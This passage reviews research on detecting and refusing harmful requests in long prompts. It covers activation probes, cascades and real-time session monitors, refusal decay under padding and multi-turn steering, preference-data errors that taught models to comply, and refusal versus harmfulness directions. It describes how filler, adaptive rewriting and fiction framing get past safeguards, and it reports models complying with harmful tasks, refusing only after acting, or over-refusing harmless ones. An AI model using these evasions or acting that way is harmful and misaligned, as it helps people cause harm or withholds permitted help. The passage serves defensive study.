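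### Misses and false alarms

Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with three Gemini models that they instructed to judge the whole prompt. The table gives percentages.

| | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Maximum probe | 0.4 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 9.5 |
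| Rolling-window probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4 | 0.2 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 0.2 | 16.0 |

The mean and attention probes did reasonably well on short attacks, so they had learned to recognize attack requests. They failed on long prompts, as the worked example predicts. According to the paper's text, the attention probe flagged too many long prompts, but in the published results it flagged none of the harmless ones and missed most of the attacks.

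Nearly all the percentages for missed long attacks correspond to whole numbers out of 231 prompts. If that was the number tested, the rolling-window probe missed seven attacks and Flash missed 14. These counts are too small to show which of the best methods is better, but the gap between 3% and 88% is clearly real.

The maximum probe with 20 heads found every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. A million tokens give each head a million chances to find a high value, much as false alarms add up when a classifier checks many pieces of a text. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and used one validation set both to pick the best version and to choose its threshold. That set contained no long prompts, so the tuning did not discourage false alarms on them.

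The 82% also depends on how Google's researchers weighed the two kinds of error. In their main results, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack. When they made it count 50 times as much, the 20-head probe flagged 23% of the harmless long prompts and missed only 0.9% of the attacks. The rolling-window probe's false alarms fell to 0.4%, but its misses rose to 10%. A 23% false alarm rate is still far too high for a company with many users, so the rolling-window probe remains the better choice.

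An earlier method from Anthropic had a similar weakness. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a probe that keeps a running average of its token scores, with the newest token counting for half, and uses the highest value the average reaches. In Google's test, a probe of this type missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

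### Training on long prompts instead

Attention pooling works on long prompts if the probe is trained on them. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of the long attacks, presumably because it had learned to weight harmful tokens much more heavily. But training cost 22 times as much, because the internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the training chips' memory. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without any long training prompts.

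Google also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions are kept. The search started from the attention probe and arrived at designs based on the maximum. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. The scores that guided the search were based partly on long prompts, so this isn't quite a test of training on short prompts alone.

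### What a probe gains from the main model

The rolling-window probe resembles chunked detection, since both look for the worst short stretch of text, but the probe keeps the context. When it examines ten tokens on page five of the neighbour's letter, it reads internal states that the main model computed using all the earlier text. The states where he asks which nights the car's owner will be away could therefore carry information about his complaint on page one.

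Later text can't help in the same way, because a model computes the state at each token from that token and the ones before it. If the neighbour quotes a threat and only afterwards explains that he received it, the states at the threat can't reflect the explanation, so a maximum or rolling-window probe might still flag the letter.

The probe did less well when harm emerged gradually. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, while Flash missed 13.5%. The probe's training data contained only 41 such conversations, so more examples might help.

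The results on long prompts suggest that the information needed to recognise an attack remains at or near the request, even among a million tokens of code. A probe that examines every position can use it there, while an ordinary safety classifier can use it only after attention has moved it to the last token. This may be why filler degrades many of those classifiers much more than it degrades such probes. However, Flash and Pro, which also judge the whole text, missed slightly smaller shares of long attacks than of short ones.

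The probe may sometimes have succeeded by flagging the code in a prompt instead of the request. Gemini chose code related to each request, so the attack prompts may have contained more code about hacking than the harmless ones did. To rule this out, the researchers would have to put harmless requests among the same repositories. The long attacks also came from different requests than the short ones, so comparisons between short and long attacks are only approximate.

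### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Most prompts are easy to judge, so Google combined its probe with a larger model in a cascade. The probe uses two thresholds:

1. If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
2. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
3. If the score falls between them, a larger model decides.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a large model. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade, in which the rolling-window probe passes some prompts on to Flash, made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so the exact saving is unclear, but it is large either way.

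The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The error bars overlap for most of the combinations tested, and the measure of error is a weighted average that can hide a serious failure. The attention probe ranks above Flash-Lite, with a weighted error of 3.53% compared with 3.71%, despite missing 88% of long attacks.

A cascade can do better than either of its parts if they make different mistakes. Flash corrects some of the probe's mistakes on cases where the probe is uncertain, and the probe is sometimes confident and right where Flash would have been wrong. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error. Pairing the probe with Flash worked better than pairing it with Pro at every level of cost.

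However, the larger model can't correct the first stage's confident mistakes, because it never receives those prompts. With the mean probe as the first stage, nearly all the long attacks would probably have passed without reaching Flash. LongGuard's routing system avoids this by rechecking every text that its classifier first labels safe, but this takes far more work.

Neither better pooling nor a cascade solves the problem of attackers who adapt to the defence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attack requests to disguise their purpose, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite recent work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Filler added without the probe in mind is a much easier problem than text written to evade it. Their findings still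 shaped the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

### Adding a classification instruction

A probe may also work better if the main model is instructed to classify the text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) recommended this method, called prompted probing, for developers who can spare some extra computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) tested which part of the instruction matters.

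They appended a short passage to each user's message and trained a probe on the model's internal state at the passage's last token. The model processes the passage on a temporary branch, so it doesn't affect the answer the user receives. They used 13 collections of harmless prompts, harmful requests and attempts to manipulate a model, and always tested a probe on a collection it hadn't been trained on. The table shows how many percentage points the added passage changed the chance that a random malicious prompt scored higher than a random harmless one.

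| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking the model for a classification helped more than asking it to read carefully. Asking for "A or B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious or benign", although it gives the model nothing specific to look for, so the gain seems different from the benefit students get from reading with specific questions in mind. David and Fomin conclude that the classification format produces most of the gain. Qwen gained little, probably because its probe was already doing well.

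Naming the categories mattered more when false alarms had to be rare. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the "malicious or benign" instruction raised the share of malicious prompts detected by about 20 points for Llama and 24 for Gemma. The "A or B" instruction raised it by 18 points for Gemma but lowered it by 8 for Llama.

The case for a classification instruction is weaker for probes that pool over many tokens, as Google's do. David and Fomin tried four types of pooling on each model. At the layers they treat as primary, the "malicious or benign" instruction improved the average score by 1.7 points, and the fact about the ocean improved it by 1.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding any text at all, though all the added passages began with the words "CRITICAL REMINDER", which may have had an effect of their own.

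It is also unclear whether the method would help with a long letter, because the tests used ordinary chat messages and didn't vary the amount of filler. An instruction at the end can't change the internal states at the threat, since the model has already computed them. It can only add new states at the end, which have to get information about the threat through attention. Dilution might therefore affect a probe that relies on the last token in the same way as it affects a safety classifier. Putting the instruction before the letter would let it influence every state in the letter, but the model would have to process the whole letter again for the check.

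### Monitoring a long session as it happens

A company that runs AI agents needs to know when a session becomes harmful in time to intervene. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes Iris Cyber Probe, which gives a new score after every token. The probe works on Beam, a model from Reflection AI.

Alfano and colleagues divided long sessions into chunks to train and test the probe. A language model chose the boundaries from the ends of sentences, paragraphs and blocks of code, so that each chunk contained a single request, action or explanation. It then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, taking into account the session up to that point, and labelled the chunk harmful or harmless. If its answers could support either label, the chunk stayed unlabelled. This produced more than a million labelled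 chunks for training, from sessions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens.

When in use, the probe processes the session without dividing it. It keeps a summary of 128 numbers and updates it at each token. How much the summary changes depends on the token, so the probe can learn to retain signs of an earlier suspicious request while processing harmless output. In an average, every new token would dilute those signs.

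The next table compares this probe with two simpler ones and with Kimi K3, a large language model that judged each chunk along with the text before it. Alfano and colleagues set every threshold to flag about 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The figures are percentages from a separate test set.

| | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
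|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1 | 10.8 | 94.1 | 5.4 |
| Attention probe | 88.4 | 16.7 | 93.0 | 6.0 |
| Probe that scores each token separately | 83.3 | 8.7 | 92.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7 | 7.2 | 92.6 | 5.9 |

All four detected almost the same share of harmful sessions, because a single alert anywhere in a session is enough to flag it. They differed much more in how well they located the harm. The comparison with Kimi K3 somewhat favours the probes, because the same labelling process produced both their training data and the test labels. Kimi K3 received the policy but was not trained on data from that process.

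Labelling chunks instead of whole sessions greatly changed where the probes raised alerts. In one matched comparison, probes trained with chunk labels scored 0.90 at separating harmful from harmless requests, and probes trained with one label per session scored 0.64, where chance is 0.5. The session-label probes were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm (0.96 versus 0.95). Kramár and colleagues gave each training prompt a single label, which suits a system that only has to flag or pass the whole prompt.

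Within harmful sessions, the Iris probe's alerts often did not match the chunks labelled harmful. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in these sessions, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues inspected these flagged chunks and found that many appeared to contain harm that the labelling had missed, so some of the alerts may have been correct. In 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alert came during the first harmful chunk. It came before that chunk in 279 sessions and after it in 795, and the other 168 sessions produced no alert.

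The probes and the language models both became less accurate as more text preceded a chunk, though the Iris probe was the most accurate at every length. These results don't isolate the effect of filler, because longer sessions also contained different material. Only 29 of the test sessions in this comparison reached 128,000 tokens.

The Iris probe rarely raised false alarms on ordinary work, even though long sessions give a probe many chances to do so. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another collection, some about a million tokens long. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, but it judged whole sessions rather than every token. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed Beam's output by only 0.6% when it ran on an extra chip.

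Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that a separate automated system had carried out against Beam. Of these attacks, 8.3% had succeeded, and 0.6% both succeeded and escaped the probe. But the attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it.

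## Refusal when a request sits in a long prompt

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models still refuse harmful requests accompanied by up to 200,000 tokens of other text. As the text grew longer, one model refused much more often and another much less. Both became far worse at harmless tasks, so the changes in their refusal rates are hard to interpret.

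### Harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

The tasks came from AgentHarm, a public test that gives an AI agent simulated tools, such as a search engine or a way to post on social media. Its 44 public test tasks cover eight kinds of harm, including fraud and disinformation. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version of each task, which lists the steps and names the first tool to use. All four models could do these tasks without padding, so any later failure had to come from the padding. The researchers also gave the models harmless tasks with the same padding.

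They tried four kinds of padding:

- random tokens
- passages from fiction
- Wikipedia articles and textbook passages related to the kind of harm
- descriptions of other tasks, which the model was told to ignore

The last kind isn't distractor text, because some of the other tasks were harmful too. The table shows the results when the researchers put random tokens after the task, with up to 150,000 tokens for GPT-5 and 200,000 for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast.

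| | Longest input the model accepts | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from about 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

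Hadeliya and colleagues give two different figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate on harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens. The rate is about 10% in the abstract, but about 40% in the results section, which is half the rate without padding. Refusals fell either way, but it is unclear by how much.

Grok may have refused less because 200,000 tokens of padding after the task put its instruction to refuse very far from the start of its answer. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company tells the model not to answer requests that show clear intent to cause certain serious harms. This instruction is in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation. Hadeliya and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they couldn't rule out that safety filters run by the companies providing access to the models affected the results.

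GPT-5's steadiness is also hard to compare with the other results. GPT-5 often responds to a harmful request by offering a harmless alternative, and the language model that judged refusals tended not to recognize these answers as refusals. The researchers therefore used a stronger judge with revised instructions for GPT-5 alone.

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 10% to 20% of tasks in most categories, regardless of the padding, and none in disinformation or copyright. Padding can't reduce a model's refusals of harmful requests that it doesn't refuse even when they're short.

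### Refusal or confusion

A model given 200,000 random tokens may say it can't help because it can't identify the task, so a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean the model has become more cautious. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

Some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals were probably a response to the harm, not just a result of confusion. AgentHarm gives each harmful task a harm score between 0 and 1, based on how much of it the agent completes. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's average harm score fell to about a third of its original level, while its score on harmless tasks fell only to a half. Confusion alone should have reduced both by about the same proportion. The share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, and combining that fall with the halved score on harmless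 tasks gives about a third. This calculation is rough, because the harmful tasks may also have been harder to do with padding.

The model's refusals also didn't keep rising as the prompt grew. With 800,000 tokens, it refused less often than with 200,000, although its ability had fallen further, and it scored about the same on harmful and harmless tasks.

Grok refused less as the prompt grew, but by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it could do little harm. A low harm score from such an agent isn't evidence of safety. A model that refused less while staying capable would be dangerous, and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a mild version of this. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its harm score rose slightly as its refusals fell.

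Researchers need the refusal rate on harmless tasks at every prompt length to tell whether a model's refusals reflect caution or confusion. This rate serves the same purpose as a classifier's false alarm rate. When a model refuses 40% of harmful tasks, also refusing 35% of harmless ones suggests mostly confusion, while refusing only 2% of them shows that it can still distinguish the two.

GPT-4.1-nano also completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction or encyclopaedia articles, which are closer to the text of an ordinary long letter, than when it was random tokens. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task instead of after it. The task was then next to the point where the model began its response, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that distance lowers performance even when a model can retrieve the information it needs.

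### Refusing after the work has begun

A refusal is delayed if it comes after an agent has used at least one tool. Suppose the neighbour asks an agent to find out when the owner of the blue car will be on holiday, and then to send her a threat. If the agent looks up the dates but declines to write the threat, it has refused, but the neighbour now has the dates. A chatbot that answers in a single message doesn't have this problem because it takes no actions before it answers.

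The refusal rate doesn't distinguish delayed refusals from immediate ones. The harm score is more informative here because it gives partial credit for the steps an agent completed before stopping.

Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that delayed refusals happen because the early steps of a harmful task are often harmless on their own. A model may run a search and refuse only when it has to post the result. But AgentHarm prompts describe the whole task at the start, so the model could have refused before using any tools.

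Only a small share of the refusals were delayed. That share grew with the padding, especially for Grok, and Hadeliya and colleagues take this as a sign that long inputs weaken early detection of harm. The share would also grow if immediate refusals became rarer while delayed ones stayed as common as before. Under either explanation, Grok stopped fewer harmful tasks before taking any action. The researchers recommend monitoring an agent's intermediate actions. A probe that gives a new score after every token makes this possible.

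### Harmful requests about a long document

Random tokens are unrelated to the request, but people usually give a chatbot a long document to ask about it. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests 1,543 such cases. Its 46 annotators searched the web for documents on topics such as fraud, self-harm and gender bias. They wrote three harmful instructions for each document, and the researchers kept the one most likely to draw an unsafe answer. The documents averaged 5,424 words.

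Each of 16 models was tested twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and passed only if both answers were safe. Three copies of GPT-4o mini judged the answers. One listed the risks in the instruction, one summarised the document and the third gave the verdict. The verdicts matched human labels on 92% of a test set of 500 answers.

For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model answered safely. The last column is the square of the rate for the instruction alone, which is the expected rate if the document had no effect and the two answers were independent.

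| | Instruction alone | With document, safe both times | Expected from two independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |

All 16 models did worse with the document, but the scoring rule accounts for part of the drop. A model has two chances to fail with the document, one in each order, and only one without it. That could explain most of the difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B. It can't explain the results for the two smallest models in the table, whose scores fell by about 60 points. The rule's effect is probably smaller than the last column implies, because a model that answers safely in one order will usually do so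 in the other.

Safety scores on short requests were a poor predictor of scores on long ones. Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the larger Llama-3.1-70B when both were given only the instruction, but less safe when they were also given the document.

#### Related text and length

Lu and colleagues then kept the length fixed and changed the content. They paired 400 instructions with the original document, a document on a different kind of harm, or random words. All four models, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, gave the fewest safe answers with the original document. The other two contexts had similar effects. Relatedness mattered much more for the GPT-4o models than for the Llama models.

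Safety classifiers, by contrast, missed slightly fewer unsafe passages when the filler was on the same topic. The difference may arise because a model answering a question about a document on fraud has a task that seems legitimate, and may treat a harmful instruction as part of it.

The document may also lead the model to use related knowledge. In one case, GPT-4o mini gave harmful details that weren't in the document, although it had refused the same instruction without the document. It can't have been simply copying, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

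To test the effect of length, Lu and colleagues cut 200 long documents into paragraphs of about 100 words and built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. The two GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, while the Llama models kept becoming less safe as the text grew. The experiment doesn't fully isolate length, since each longer version added less relevant paragraphs. This drop in relevance could have hidden a harmful effect of length on the GPT-4o models.

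#### Reminding the model about safety

Adding a reminder to the prompt reversed much of the drop in safe responses caused by the document. GPT-4o's safe rate rose from 40.4% to 87.4% with a short instruction to answer responsibly, and to 95.2% with a stronger one that put safety ahead of helpfulness. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 13.4% to 60.2% with the short instruction and 84.4% with the stronger one. Both models could evidently respond safely to most of the harmful instructions, even with the document present, once they were told to put safety first. By comparison, warnings helped people much less when they answered the Moses question.

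However, LongSafety contains only harmful instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from models refusing more often overall, including when people ask harmless questions about documents on fraud or self-harm.

### A short instruction about format

Even a short distractor can stop a model from refusing. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri describe this fault in OLMo 2 7B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. The model refused certain harmful requests but often complied when the user added a few harmless words about the answer's format. The request still made up most of the prompt, so neither dilution nor length can explain the change.

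Ai2 had published versions of the model from different stages of its training, which let the researchers find out when the fault appeared. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then went through preference training, in which it learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Before preference training, the model refused the requests with or without the added words, but afterwards the added words led it to comply. The effect was stronger in a version with 32 billion parameters.

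Xiao and Aranguri traced the fault to particular training pairs in three steps:

1. They took 150 harmful requests that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. For each one, they subtracted the average internal state for the refusal from the average internal state for the harmful answer. The mean of these differences represents the behaviour the model had learned.
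2. They calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of about 378,000 training pairs.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed in the same direction as the learned behaviour.

The pairs at the top of the ranking were harmful requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. Their labels were reversed, so the answer that complied was marked as preferred and the refusal as rejected. GPT-4o had used a rubric to grade answers from a pool of 20 language models, and the answer with the highest grade became the preferred one. A grader that gives credit for following instructions could easily rate a harmful answer in the right format above a refusal, though Goodfire didn't test whether this caused the errors.

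The researchers then changed the data, repeated the preference training and tested the result on 120 requests from a collection of real chats.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Removing or swapping pairs made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, and swapping also made it slightly less accurate in mathematics. Because the researchers retrained the model each time, the results are good evidence that the pairs caused much of the fault rather than merely resembling it.

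Splitting the prompt or sharpening attention wouldn't help here, because this model already had access to the whole request and had learned to comply. Its failure to refuse doesn't show whether it still recognized the request as harmful.

Similar errors have turned up in other data. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that preference training on two other open datasets, Tulu 3 and Dolci (the preference data for Ai2's later Olmo 3 models), also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, particularly ones presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual examples in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance (Ai2, 2026). Correcting for these examples kept most of the general improvement from preference training without the loss of safety.

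### What developers report about long conversations

Models refuse openly harmful requests in long texts far more reliably than requests whose harmful purpose they have to infer. In a conversation, that purpose may become clear only after many turns. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

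Developers now test for this before releasing a model and publish some of the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, compares single requests with conversations of many turns. In the conversations, another Claude model plays a user who tries to steer Opus 5 towards a harmful outcome. The table gives the percentage of requests or conversations that Opus 5 handled acceptably. The last column shows results for Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, which adds a system prompt with safety instructions.

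| | Single requests, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 100 | 86 | 99 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3 | 69 | 90 |
| Election integrity | 100 | 91 | 91 |

Factors other than length also lower the scores for conversations. The simulated user pushes harder as the conversation goes on, and one bad answer fails the whole conversation. A model that handled 99% of turns well would pass only about 90% of ten-turn conversations, even if length had no effect on its answers. The standards also differ between topics. On self-harm, the weaknesses Anthropic describes include long-winded answers and speculation about a diagnosis, which are very different from carrying out a harmful request.

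Anthropic could isolate the effect of length by putting the same harmful request at the end of harmless conversations of different lengths, with a harmless request as a control.

In some of the failures, Opus 5 did miss the purpose of the request. It was too willing to accept an innocent explanation, especially when the request was presented as fiction or a mock-up. In some child safety conversations, it assumed the user meant well and gave detailed information, then refused once later messages made the bad intent plainer. As with an agent's delayed refusal, the user keeps whatever the model has already provided.

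The system prompt raised the self-harm score by about 21 points, but each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Instructions at the start can evidently still work after many turns, so the position of Grok's instructions may not be the cause of its fall. Anthropic's test also left out the probes and other monitoring it runs on its deployed models, so the scores understate the protection users get.

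Models don't always improve on single requests and conversations together. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, performed about as well as its predecessor overall, but Anthropic found that it tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation.

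*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT notice subtle signs of risk as they build up. OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from people trying to break its safeguards. It reports that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests. It also reports improvement in severe cases where the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

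## Recognising harm without refusing

Refusal rates can't show whether a model that complied had failed to recognise the harm or had recognised it and answered anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers look for separate signs of harm and of refusal in a model's internal states. Zhao and colleagues did this in July 2025 with open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

### Finding a direction inside a model

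Researchers can treat the internal state at a token as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers, often several thousand. To find a direction for harmfulness, they take the states at one layer and one token position and subtract one average from another:

direction = average state for harmful instructions − average state for harmless instructions

Suppose each state has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction runs along the first number. A new instruction with the state (2.5, 4) is probably harmful, because 2.5 is closer to 3 than to 1. Its second number, which might reflect the language of the instruction, doesn't affect this classification.

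A direction found this way reflects anything that consistently differs between the two groups. If all the harmful instructions were short and all the harmless ones long, it would partly measure length. As with a probe, finding a direction doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's state while it processes a harmless instruction. If the model uses the direction, it should then treat the instruction as harmful.

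### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction, which makes models refuse harmless requests when researchers add it to the models' internal states. Others often assumed that it also measured harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues had taken the states at the end of the prompt. The prompt ends slightly after the user's last word because chat software adds formatting markers to show that the user has finished. Zhao and colleagues compared the state at the last token of the prompt with the state at the last token of the user's instruction.

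Harm and refusal usually go together, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes. The table shows which correctly handled instructions the mistakes resembled.

| | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions the model accepted | Harmful ones it refused | Harmless ones it accepted |
| Harmless instructions the model refused | Harmless ones it accepted | Harmful ones it refused |

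The model's hidden state at the end of the instruction reflects whether the request is harmful, but a few tokens later it reflects whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

### A question that separates the two directions

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each instruction, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

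For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction generally changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

If the model still answers "No" when the refusal direction is added, this could mean that the direction leaves the model's judgment alone, or just that it makes negative words more likely. In an example from the researchers' conference slides, the model correctly answers "Certainly" for a harmful request, but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". A direction that represented harm would have left "Certainly" in place, so the refusal direction seems to promote the wording of a refusal even when that wording gives the wrong answer.

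A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to help. The researchers agreed that the effect may be shallow, and added that without the two fixed answers, a steered model might decline in some cases and say something like "No" in others. The test is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about what the refusal direction represents.

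### A detector built on the harmfulness signal

If a model's internal state indicates harm even in requests that it accepts, a detector can use that state directly. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard flags an instruction when the model's state at the instruction's last token is closer to the group of states for harmful instructions than to the group for harmless ones. On persuasive requests that Qwen2 had complied with, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

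That gap is unusually wide. Across all the types of manipulated request they tried, the researchers describe Latent Guard as comparable to Llama Guard 3 or better. The 75% comes from harmful requests, so it measures recall, not false alarms. However, Latent Guard also did well on harmless instructions that the models had wrongly refused, so it doesn't flag everything. Models retrained to accept harmful instructions still had largely the same harmfulness signal.

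Other detectors support the basic finding. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that probes separated harmful prompts from others with up to 99% accuracy before the model began its answer, including prompts the model went on to obey. Its detector missed half as many harmful prompts as the models failed to refuse. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tracks the signal across layers, and its detector scored an F1 of 98.4 on manipulated requests, compared with 96.9 for the best safety classifier in the comparison.

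A single harmfulness direction won't cover every kind of harm, though. Zhao and colleagues found that the direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), a general harmfulness probe never exceeded 65% accuracy on requests that violated someone's privacy only because of the context. The neighbour's question about which nights the car's owner will be away is harmful in much the same way.

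Like other probes that read only the last token, Latent Guard may be vulnerable to filler. In the neighbour's letter, that token comes about 1,500 words after the threat. *Before the Last Token* (2026) studies how safety probes fail when they read only the last token.

### Training the two directions to move together

One remedy is to detect harm separately. Another is to train the model to refuse when it recognises harm, as Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) did with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in *HARC*.

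They first confirmed that the two directions separate, although in Llama the separation depends on the layer. It was smallest around layer 12 and largest in layers 20 to 28. They then looked at the model's states during the first 32 tokens of its answer. Some manipulated requests had not registered as harmful when the model processed them, but the harmfulness signal appeared once it was writing the harmful answer.

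Harm is easier to recognise in the answer than in the request, because the answer states openly what the request disguised. By then, however, the model is usually already committed to answering. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) also found a signal of harm, separate from the refusal direction, in the first few tokens of an answer.

For a harmful prompt, HARC adds this penalty during training:

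penalty = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

h is the cosine similarity between the model's state and the harmfulness direction, r is the state's cosine similarity to the refusal direction, and m is a target that both should reach on harmful prompts. If m were 0.3, a harmful prompt with h = 0.4 and r = 0.1 would have a penalty of 0 + 0.2. The model's state already represents the harm, so training only has to strengthen the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies whenever h or r is above zero. Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer.

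The table gives percentages. The first column is the average over four types of manipulated request, and the last is the average over five general tests. XSTest and CoCoNot are collections of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

| | Harmful answers | Refused in XSTest | Refused in CoCoNot | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 66.8 |
| Llama, trained on example refusals | 15.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 | 64.7 |
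| Llama, preference training | 6.7 | 48.8 | 22.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 67.0 |
| Qwen, original | 63.2 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen, trained on example refusals | 25.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen, preference training | 32.4 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 71.7 |

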